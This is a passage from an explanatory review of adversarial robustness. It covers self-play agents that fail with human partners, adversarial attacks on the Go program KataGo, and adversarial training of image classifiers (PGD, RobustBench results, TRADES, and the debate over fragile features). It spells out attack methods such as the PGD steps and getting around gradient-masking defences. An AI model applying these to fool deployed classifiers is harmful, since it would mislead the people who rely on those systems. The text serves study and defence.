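A self-play agent can also fail with a cooperative partner, even if it plays an equilibrium strategy. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both step to their left or both step to their right, but they block each other if one is used to stepping left and the other right.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this problem using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for delivering soup. Across five kitchens, self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model trained to imitate human players. Agents trained with a human model did better. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly, perhaps because people can adapt to an unfamiliar partner.

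Training with more varied partners reduces the need for human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) ran self-play several times from different random starting points and saved copies of the agents at different stages of training. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of these copies, including the less skilled ones. In a study with 114 people, this agent scored higher than ordinary self-play agents, and participants preferred working with it.

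Varying the task can also help. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) kept a single training partner but kept changing the kitchen, using a program that can generate billions of layouts. These agents worked better with real people than agents trained with the comparison methods. A private routine that depends on one kitchen's layout is useless in the next, so the agents had to learn something more general. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' self-play drivers had similarly varied training and also did well in unfamiliar traffic.

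In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete, but none gets far without support from others. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent entirely by self-play for a version without negotiation. Their method produced superhuman play in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, however, one copy of the agent playing with six agents built from human data scored less than an equal share of one-seventh (about 14%). It had learned a way of playing that worked among its own copies but didn't fit the way people play.

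The team's remedy was to keep self-play close to human habits. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained a policy $\tau$ to imitate people, and then sought a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

The first term is the expected score. The second is a penalty that grows as the agent's move probabilities differ more from those of human players, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary self-play, and if $\lambda$ is very large, the agent just imitates people. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, two versions of the resulting agent ranked first and third by Elo rating.

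### Too little variety, or a limit of the networks?

KataGo's weakness may come from training against opponents that were too alike. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the cause and regard self-play as a likely remaining candidate, because playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration. The Overcooked results support this explanation, since more varied training improved cooperation without human data. KataGo also learned to beat each particular attack quickly. Over the nine rounds, defence took 282 GPU-days, while the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The network can evidently play many of these positions correctly once it has practised them.

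The other explanation is that the networks generalise badly, whatever opponents they meet. A human who understands one cyclic attack can defend against nearly all of them by capturing the stones inside the ring. KataGo trained against nine successive attackers, including the original, and still lost to variations that look trivial to people. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes a related weakness in Leela Zero, another self-play program, which sometimes can't tell when a large group is one move from capture. It suggests that such networks learn layers of rules of thumb that nearly always work, rather than a correct general method.

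The nine rounds don't settle the question, because they included less variety than their number suggests. Each attacker started from the previous one, and training didn't reward it for finding a second trick once one worked. All of them used cyclic attacks, so KataGo may have trained against too few kinds of ring to learn what the rings have in common. That would still be a weakness compared with people, who need far fewer examples, but more varied training might fix it.

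A direct test would be to generate rings of many sizes with varied arrangements of stones inside, train KataGo on most of them and hold out the rest. If KataGo still failed on the held-out rings after extensive training, the problem would more likely be the network or the way it learns. Success would show that KataGo can learn the general rule from varied examples, but it would not be enough to make KataGo robust, since the gift attack doesn't involve a ring.

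Such variety takes a lot of compute when each new attack requires its own training run. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing attacks that need less compute or using methods such as policy-space response oracles, which build up a pool of different opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations where an agent makes mistakes, without training an opponent to reach them. This could supply many more weaknesses to train on, although a situation matters less if no opponent can bring it about.

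In Diplomacy, more varied opponents might stop an agent from relying on one convention, but the agent can't learn from them which conventions people use unless some of them behave like people. In Go, by contrast, any opponent that exposes a mistake is useful, however strangely it plays.

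## Does training on attacks make image classifiers robust?

Training an image classifier on attacked pictures makes it much more robust to the same kind of attack. An ordinary classifier can label about 95% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but none of them after an attacker has changed each pixel by up to 3%. The best classifiers trained on such attacks still label nearly three-quarters of the altered pictures correctly. But this protection takes enormous amounts of data and computation, and it can fail when pictures change in other ways.

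Attacks are much easier to produce for images than for Go. Each new adversary for KataGo took hundreds or thousands of GPU-days to train, whereas a program can find a damaging change to a picture in a few passes through the classifier. Developers can therefore generate a new attack on every training picture each time they use it. If a large supply of attacks were enough to produce robustness, image classifiers should be robust by now.

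### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". An attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. The total shift is

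$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big|=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

With 1,000 weights of 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, changing each pixel moves the score by 0.001, but together the changes move it by 1.0. A picture that scored 0.8 for "cat" now scores −0.2 and is classified as "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.03. A classifier that is accurate on images with random noise can therefore fail under attack.

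Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued in 2014 that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough over short distances for many small changes to an input to add up to a large change in the output. Even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers that an attacker can change.

A defender can also train a linear classifier directly on its worst-case score, which is the ordinary score minus $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$. This favours classifiers that put their weight on a few informative pixels instead of spreading it over many weak ones. Neural networks have no such formula, so developers have to search for the worst change to each picture.

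### Projected gradient descent

The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues trains the network on the most damaging permitted change to each picture. If the error were small for that change, no permitted attack could succeed. In practice, the search for the most damaging change may miss it, so a low measured error suggests robustness but does not prove it.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

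1. Add a small random change to the picture.
2. Run the picture through the network and calculate how the error would change with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the error.
4. If any pixel is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train the network on the result with the correct label.

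If $L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ is the error of a network with parameters $\theta$ on picture $x$ with correct label $y$ after a change $\delta$, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big)$$

For colour pictures, Mądry and colleagues let the attack change each brightness value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, in seven steps of 2. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the attack adds seven pairs of passes to the one pair needed to update the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that with the now common ten-step attack, each update takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

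A single large step takes much less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that it could be useless for training. When the permitted change was large, the network learned to handle only the narrow set of pictures that one-step attacks produce and had no robustness to PGD. Later one-step methods work better for small changes. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 work on more efficient training, compares one of them, N-FGSM, with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With a limit of 8/255, training with N-FGSM gave 22.68% robust accuracy and training with PGD gave 23.78%. With a limit of 32/255, PGD still gave 4.13%, but N-FGSM fell to zero.

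Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds nearly the worst change to a picture by running it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The final errors were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The experiment can't rule out a worse change that gradients don't lead to.

### From 44% to 74%

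Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cats, horses and trucks. Mądry and colleagues' network labelled 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. On handwritten digits, their network reached 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. A network trained only on unaltered digits fell from 99.2% to 6.4% after a single attack step.

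The size of the network mattered a great deal. Small networks that could learn the digits under ordinary training gave the same answer for every picture when trained against PGD. A robust classifier has to keep the boundary between classes at a distance from every picture, which requires a more complicated boundary than just separating the pictures. Theory also suggests that robustness requires a larger network. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, for certain kinds of data, a network needs many more parameters to fit its training examples smoothly than to fit them at all.

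RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has tracked progress since 2020 using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. The CIFAR-10 figures below come from RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, which records the leaderboard as of late 2020, and from later tables in *RobustBench* by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. In the threat model, an attacker with full access to the network can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

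| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best in 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Progress at the top of this leaderboard seems to have nearly stopped. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 98 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models in July 2026. None was more recent than 2024, and their average robust accuracy was 53.44%. Newer papers often try to improve smaller networks instead. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component that changes a network's internal signals, and reports a 4.99% gain in robust accuracy against a combination of attacks for a small adversarially trained network.

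Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. The best CIFAR-100 model in Croce and colleagues' tables reaches 42.66% under the same threat model. The best model on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, reaches 59.68%, even though the attacker may change each pixel by only half as much.

### Why robustness needs more data

In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why robust classifiers need more data. They studied two classes that differ slightly in every coordinate, with noise obscuring the difference. A single labelled example can be enough to classify new examples accurately, but they proved that resisting attacks takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates, whatever the training method.

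The linear formula shows where the extra requirement comes from. In an invented case, each input has 10,000 coordinates. One class has a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, the other has the reverse, and every value also carries random noise with a typical size of 4. A classifier uses the values of one example from the first class as its weights. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out when the classifier scores a new example. New examples from the first class score about 10,000, give or take 1,700, so the classifier nearly always gets them right.

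An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can lower the score by half the sum of the absolute weights. The noise in the weights doesn't cancel in this sum, which is about 33,000, so the score drops by about 16,500 and nearly every example is misclassified. If the classifier averages 16 training examples instead, the noise in each weight shrinks to a typical size of 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800 and almost always fails. The classifier was already accurate with one example, so it needed the other 15 only for robustness.

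Real classifiers also benefit from more data. On RobustBench's 2020 leaderboard, one network design reached 57.14% robust accuracy with CIFAR-10's own training images and 65.87% when more were added. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so developers now use image generators to make more. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, seven-eighths of them synthetic. Another of their networks reached 71.7% robust accuracy with no real training images.

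### Robust overfitting

Longer training can also make a classifier less robust. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter called this robust overfitting in 2020. Accuracy on attacked training pictures keeps rising, but accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks and then falls. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the peak comes immediately after the first reduction in the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network. Under one attack, the accuracy of one of its CIFAR-10 networks fell from 46.74% at its best to 39.90% at the end of training. The network's accuracy on unattacked pictures fell only from 83.71% to 83.21%, so a developer who tracked only that figure could easily miss the loss of robustness.

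Rice and colleagues found that stopping adversarial training at the right moment roughly matched the robustness gains from nearly all the improvements proposed by then. A new method can therefore look better than an old one only because its developers stopped training at a better time.

### Changes left out of training

The threat model so far limits the change to each pixel, but an attacker might instead face a limit on the total change. The total is often measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the limit for CIFAR-10 is usually 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An attacker could reach this limit by changing a single pixel value by 0.5, about 16 times the per-pixel limit of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives a total of about 1.74, more than three times the limit on the total. A defence can therefore withstand every attack under one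 limit and still fail under the other.

Training on several kinds of attack makes image classifiers more robust, but not fully robust. Tramèr and Boneh showed in 2019 that making a classifier more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another. The same year, Maini, Wong and Kolter trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against attacks under three limits on how much a picture could change. At each step in creating an attack, they tried a change under each limit and kept the most damaging one. The classifier withstood all three kinds of attack on 47.0% of test pictures, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

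Adversarially trained classifiers can also do badly on pictures altered in ways that nobody designed to fool them. Croce and colleagues tested four classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary classifier labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. An attacker under the usual limit couldn't produce this fog, because it changes a picture by much more than a few brightness levels per pixel.

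Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the common corruptions in the CIFAR-10 test, such as blur and noise. One adversarially trained network classified 82.82% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary network. But networks trained with methods designed for such corruptions exceeded 90%, so developers who expect bad weather or blurry images have better options than training on attacks.

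### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more data could solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the error:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants the team estimated from the results. More parameters shrink the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither affects $E$. Better synthetic pictures also reduced the error, so the team let $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of these pictures.

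The fit suggests that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, a developer should use a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many pictures. Earlier teams had used networks that were too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues followed the formula and trained a network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder, using the same amount of computation. Robust accuracy rose by about one point to 71.59%. They used more computation to reach their record of 73.71%.

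The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. Reaching the team's estimate of human performance, also about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. That is hundreds of millions of times as much computation as the record-setting model took. These predictions extend far beyond the experiments and apply only to current methods, so the exact figures deserve little confidence. But the predictions still suggest that scale alone is unlikely to close the gap with humans soon.

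To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network had got wrong. They got about 64% right. Assuming people would label all the other pictures correctly, human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or produced a clear picture of something else. Without these, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. Invalid pictures account for some of the apparent gap, but 1,902 of the network's mistakes were on pictures that people could still recognise.

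The attack searched for changes that would fool the network, not the three volunteers, so the human figure of 90% does not measure how robust people are. Its close match with the predicted ceiling for networks may also be partly a coincidence. A future network would face attacks designed for it, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite research showing that attacks on more robust networks fool people more easily. The share of invalid pictures could therefore rise as networks improve, unless benchmarks exclude them.

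### Attacks designed for the defence

All these figures depend on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled 56.1% of pictures correctly after a one-step attack, but only 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Testing with the weaker attack alone would have overestimated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

Some early claims overstated robustness even more. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every pixel of every picture the same grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. The reported accuracy was that high only because the test used a one-step attack that was far too weak.

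Defences can also disable an attack without making the classifier more robust. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't alter the rounded value, so the calculated gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But changes that push enough pixels over a rounding threshold could still alter the label. An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it by calculating gradients as if the rounding weren't there.

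Many defences on RobustBench's 2020 leaderboard were less robust than their original tests had suggested. Four had robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack, hardly better than no defence. Even the careful work on robust overfitting had reported 58% robust accuracy for a network that scored 53.42% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, however, so developers can end up with defences that resist it but not other attacks. KataGo's defences similarly beat old adversaries but lost to new ones. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude most defences that block gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation process while classifying a picture. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, and will list a lower robust accuracy for that defence if one succeeds.

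That policy might explain conflicting figures for MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training. Bunzel reports a robust accuracy of 75.28% for one MeanSparse network, which would make it the most robust on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10%, slightly below the record of Bartoldson and colleagues. A stronger attack could account for the difference of about two points, which is nearly as large as the gain between the 2023 and 2024 records.

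*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) presents a defence that needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. The defence classifies a picture by its distance from typical examples of each class, and adjusts those examples according to a first guess. A small change to the picture can abruptly alter that guess, which makes gradients unreliable. Wang therefore attacks several substitute models with more useful gradients, including the original classifier, and checks whether the resulting pictures also fool the defended one. This is a much better test than running PGD alone, but someone who hadn't designed the defence might find a stronger attack.

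Mathematical guarantees of robustness don't require finding the best attack. Suppose the correct class leads the next one by a score of $m$, and a proof shows that the lead can't shrink by more than $K$ per unit of change to the picture. Then no change smaller than $m/K$ can alter the answer. But More and colleagues note that it is difficult to calculate a $K$ close to the true value for deep networks. If the proven $K$ is ten times too high, the guarantee covers only a tenth of the range over which the answer is safe.

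## What does robustness to attack cost, and what else does it change?

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures. In 2017, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly eight percentage points. The drop has since shrunk, but researchers disagree about whether it can be eliminated. The training also changes which patterns a classifier relies on. Robust classifiers can therefore be better starting points for learning other tasks, but they can also do worse on pictures altered by something other than a deliberate attack.

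### A worked example of the trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In a small version, each example is labeled cat (+1) or dog (−1) and has 101 features. One strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. The other 100 are weak. Each is 0.2 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it has the correct sign only 58% of the time.

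Averaging the weak features shrinks the noise to 0.1 and leaves the signal at 0.2. The average has the wrong sign only when noise in the wrong direction is more than twice its typical size, so a classifier that uses this average is right 97.7% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.4 can move the signal from 0.2 to −0.2, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. The same attacker can't turn a strong feature of +1 into −1.

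| Features the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Both, weighted for the best clean accuracy | 99.2% | 9.8% |

The last row assumes that the classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature, but a more sophisticated rule would have the same problem. After the attack, a cat with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unaltered dog whose strong feature is wrong. Such dogs make up 5% of all dogs, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must label at least 80% of these misleading examples correctly. It therefore mislabels at least 80% of the attacked examples that look like them. Tsipras and colleagues prove that robust accuracy in this task can't exceed 19 times the clean error, which is 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy.

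The conflict is in the task itself, so more training data wouldn't help, but a weaker attacker would. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.02, the average of the weak features would still be right 96.4% of the time under attack, and there would be no reason to use the strong feature instead.

### TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, let developers choose how much clean accuracy to give up. They divide robust error into two parts. Some pictures are wrong even without an attack. Others are right, but lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change would alter the answer. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

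$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for picture $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and $x'$ is any permitted alteration of $x$. The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered pictures. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the original and altered pictures, whether or not the original answer was correct. A search much like projected gradient descent finds the alteration that changes the output most.

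The number $\beta$ works as a dial. At zero, this is ordinary training, and higher values put more weight on keeping the answer stable. These results are for a fairly small network on CIFAR-10:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As $\beta$ increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6. On handwritten digits, where the classes are easier to tell apart, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

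With a larger network and $\beta=1$, TRADES reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues list 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' method under the same attack. TRADES did better on both measures, so part of the earlier loss in clean accuracy seems to have come from the training method. But ordinary training gave the same kind of network 95.3% clean accuracy, so most of that loss remained.

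### Is the trade-off inherent?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that classes of real pictures are well separated, unlike those in the artificial task, which overlap because of noise. They compared each training picture with the nearest one from a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one pixel value. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10 differed by 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, while attackers can usually change each value by only 0.031, so even an attacker who altered both pictures couldn't make them identical. The team found similar results in three other datasets after setting aside a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that classes in Tiny ImageNet are also well separated.

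If every cat picture is at least $2r$ away from every dog picture, some classifier can be perfectly accurate and also withstand any change of up to $r$. It gives each picture the label of the nearest cat or dog picture. A cat picture changed by up to $r$ is still within $r$ of a cat picture and at least $r$ from every dog picture. Yang and colleagues prove this for any number of classes.

But the proof assumes a classifier with access to every possible cat and dog picture, whereas Yang and colleagues measured only the pictures in the datasets. A well-separated sample is weak evidence that the classes themselves don't overlap. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the cat-and-dog task above, the closest cat and dog would typically differ by about 2 in some feature, five times the permitted change, because two examples with 101 features nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them. The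 sample would pass the separation test, yet no classifier for that task can be both 99% accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new pictures.

Their training experiments are better evidence that current methods cause part of the accuracy loss. One adversarially trained network labelled about 93% of attacked training pictures correctly but only 44% of attacked test pictures, so it was evidently large enough to fit the attacked pictures but didn't generalise well from them. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, helped on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With one robust method, it raised clean accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%. That clean accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points below the 96.7% that ordinary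 training with dropout reached. Dropout helped much less on CIFAR-10.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) attribute the loss of accuracy to a shortage of data. They show that extra examples can make a model worse even if all the labels are correct. Suppose a model predicts a value from two inputs, and the correct weights are 1 and 0. Before training, both weights are 0. The model is then trained on one example in which both inputs and the value are 1. The smallest weights that fit this example are 0.5 and 0.5, so the first weight is now closer to its correct value, but the second is no longer correct. If the inputs have variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Training on attacked pictures might mislead a network in a similar way until it has enough other data to correct the mistake.

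The team added data through robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels new pictures and adversarial training then uses them along with the original ones. The table shows how adding 500,000 pictures affected results on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
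| Adversarial, with extra pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra pictures improved the adversarially trained network on both measures, but they also helped the ordinary one. The difference in clean accuracy between the two fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training removes the loss of clean accuracy completely in linear prediction without noise, but it removed less than half of the loss in these neural networks.

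Experiments seem to conflict on whether more training data reduces the drop in clean accuracy caused by adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved the clean accuracy of digit classifiers when they had few training examples and reduced it when they had many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. These results could both be true, because Raghunathan and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, if the attack is weak, the drop first grows with more data and then disappears. If the attack is strong enough to change the correct answer, the drop never disappears.

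Human vision may not prove that a classifier can be both robust and accurate, even though people recognise pictures despite changes too small to notice. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because machines use fragile patterns that people ignore. Changes within the usual limit for CIFAR-10 can also affect people. Bartoldson and colleagues found that volunteers couldn't recognise some of the attacked pictures.

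Recent theory hasn't settled whether adversarial training must reduce clean accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for one simplified kind of network and artificial data, it generally causes a fixed loss of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes a different explanation by Preetum Nakkiran, that the loss arises because the available classifiers are too simple. The theorems prove that the trade-off is inherent in some tasks, but whether it is inherent in classifying photographs depends on the photographs and the size of the attack.

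### How large is the loss now?

Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting robust network labels 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, only 1.1 points below the ordinary classifier on RobustBench. That comparison understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the robust network had far more training data. Raghunathan and colleagues' ordinary classifier reached 96.4% with just 500,000 extra pictures, so an ordinary classifier trained on as much data as the robust network would probably beat it by at least 2.7 points.

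Smaller research models aren't trained on hundreds of millions of extra pictures, and many new methods still target the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) trains a separate network for each goal so that the two interfere less. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still described the trade-off as hard to handle.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary classifier fails on every attacked picture. In 2017, the robust network of Mądry and colleagues would have made fewer mistakes overall only if attackers had altered more than about 15% of the pictures. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the threshold is between 1.5% and 3.6%, depending on which ordinary classifier it replaces. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will rarely encounter a street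 sign altered to fool it, so its designer may prefer the more accurate classifier. But attackers choose when to attack, and the mistakes they cause may do much more harm than ordinary ones.

### Predictive but fragile features

The weak features in the worked example were useful for telling cats from dogs, but an attacker could easily reverse them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, claim that real pictures also contain such features and that ordinary classifiers depend on them. They call a feature $f$ useful if it tends to agree with the label $y$, so that the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive under the worst permitted change:

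$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\big]>0$$

In the worked example, the attack lowers this average from 0.2 to −0.2 for a weak feature and from 0.9 to 0.5 for the strong one.

One of their experiments tried to remove the fragile features from CIFAR-10. For each training picture, the team adjusted a different, randomly chosen picture until an adversarially trained network responded to it in nearly the same way as to the training picture. They gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. Because the robust network does not rely on fragile features, the adjusted pictures should contain few that match their labels. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks, had good clean accuracy and substantial robustness. When the team built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

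The other experiment kept only the fragile features. For example, the team altered a picture of a dog just enough for an ordinary classifier to classify it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network was trained on it and then tested on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the network should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

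| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every altered dog has the label "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come mostly from patterns that people can't see.

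In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that the alterations might also contain faint traces of robust features. He trained a simple classifier on only the robust features of the pictures with random wrong labels, and it got 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing. With fixed wrong labels, the same method scored only 6.8%, so his objection weakens the result for random labels but not the one for fixed labels.

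In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) created attacks that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. They fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas standard attacks fooled the newly trained one 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his attacks, the resulting network got only 2.5% of real test pictures right. These attacks apparently exploited quirks of a single network and contained no useful features.

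He also trained a network to distinguish nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule for this task could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but the network failed after changes of 0.01 because it had fitted the wrong labels. A classifier can therefore be fragile even if the task has no fragile features.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that some adversarial examples are bugs, and says the team never claimed otherwise. It argues that fixing those bugs wouldn't make classifiers robust while they also rely on useful but fragile features. Those features would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since both networks may have learned the same ones. Nakkiran's attacks support this explanation, because they contained no useful features and didn't work on other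 networks.

It is less clear how useful the fragile features are in general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they help little when networks learn without labels, and that training on robust features alone doesn't reliably make a network robust. The fragile features may be shortcuts that suit one way of training. Even then, a classifier would lose some accuracy on the usual benchmarks when adversarial training removes them.

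### Gains on other tasks

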